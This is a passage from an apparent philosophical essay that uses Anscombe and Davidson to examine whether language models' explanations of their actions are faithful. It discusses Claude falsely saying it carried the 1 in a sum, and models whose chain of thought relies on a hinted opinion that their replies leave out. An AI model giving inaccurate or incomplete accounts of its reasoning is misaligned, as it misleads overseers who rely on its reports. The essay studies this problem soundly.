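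Sometimes a question about an action is about its cause rather than the agent's reason. A woman who knows that 7 and 8 make 15 can't tell you what her brain did to get the answer, but she can still know why she wrote "15" on the form. Similarly, if Claude had a reason for writing "95", it was presumably that someone had asked for the sum, and its mistake about its method doesn't affect that reason. But this is only a partial defence of Claude's explanation, because carrying the 1 is also something that people do intentionally. Claude said it had carried the 1 when it hadn't, and it should have said that it didn't know how it had done the sum.

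The professor's opinion is different, because a sensible person might take it into account. Strictly, it is evidence that C is the right answer, and someone who asks "Why C?" is asking first for evidence, not for a reason for acting. But a recommendation can also be a reason for acting, as when an agent buys a train ticket because a website recommends the train. If the agent's chain of thought relies on the recommendation and its reply mentions only the price, then, as far as the chain of thought can show, the agent had a reason that it left out.

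The cases are hardest when neither text mentions the hint. The professor's opinion may have made the chemical argument for C look stronger, as the cold teacher's manner made his accent irritating. The chemical argument could then still be the model's reason, and the hint only a cause. Or the model may have relied on the professor's opinion without being able to report it. Researchers could try to distinguish these possibilities by telling the model that this professor is usually wrong. If the model was treating the professor's opinion as a reason, the opinion should then lose its force, as tripe would lose its appeal for the man who discovered that it contained no Vitamin X. If the hint still influenced the answer, that would suggest it was only a cause.

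Davidson could accept that a system has reasons it can't report, since for him an agent's reasons depend on which states caused its action. The system's answers are one kind of evidence about those causes, and researchers can correct them by changing the hint, the goal or the internal states and seeing whether the action changes. Anscombe could accept that an agent sometimes answers falsely, but not that its answers *never* depend on what it is doing. Such a system would have no practical knowledge, and her question "Why?" would not apply to it.

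The models in these experiments aren't in that position. The explanations they give after acting are often wrong or incomplete, but the plans they write beforehand can guide what they do. For Anscombe, it would matter most whether an agent that notices it has departed from its plan corrects what it did or just writes a new explanation to fit it.
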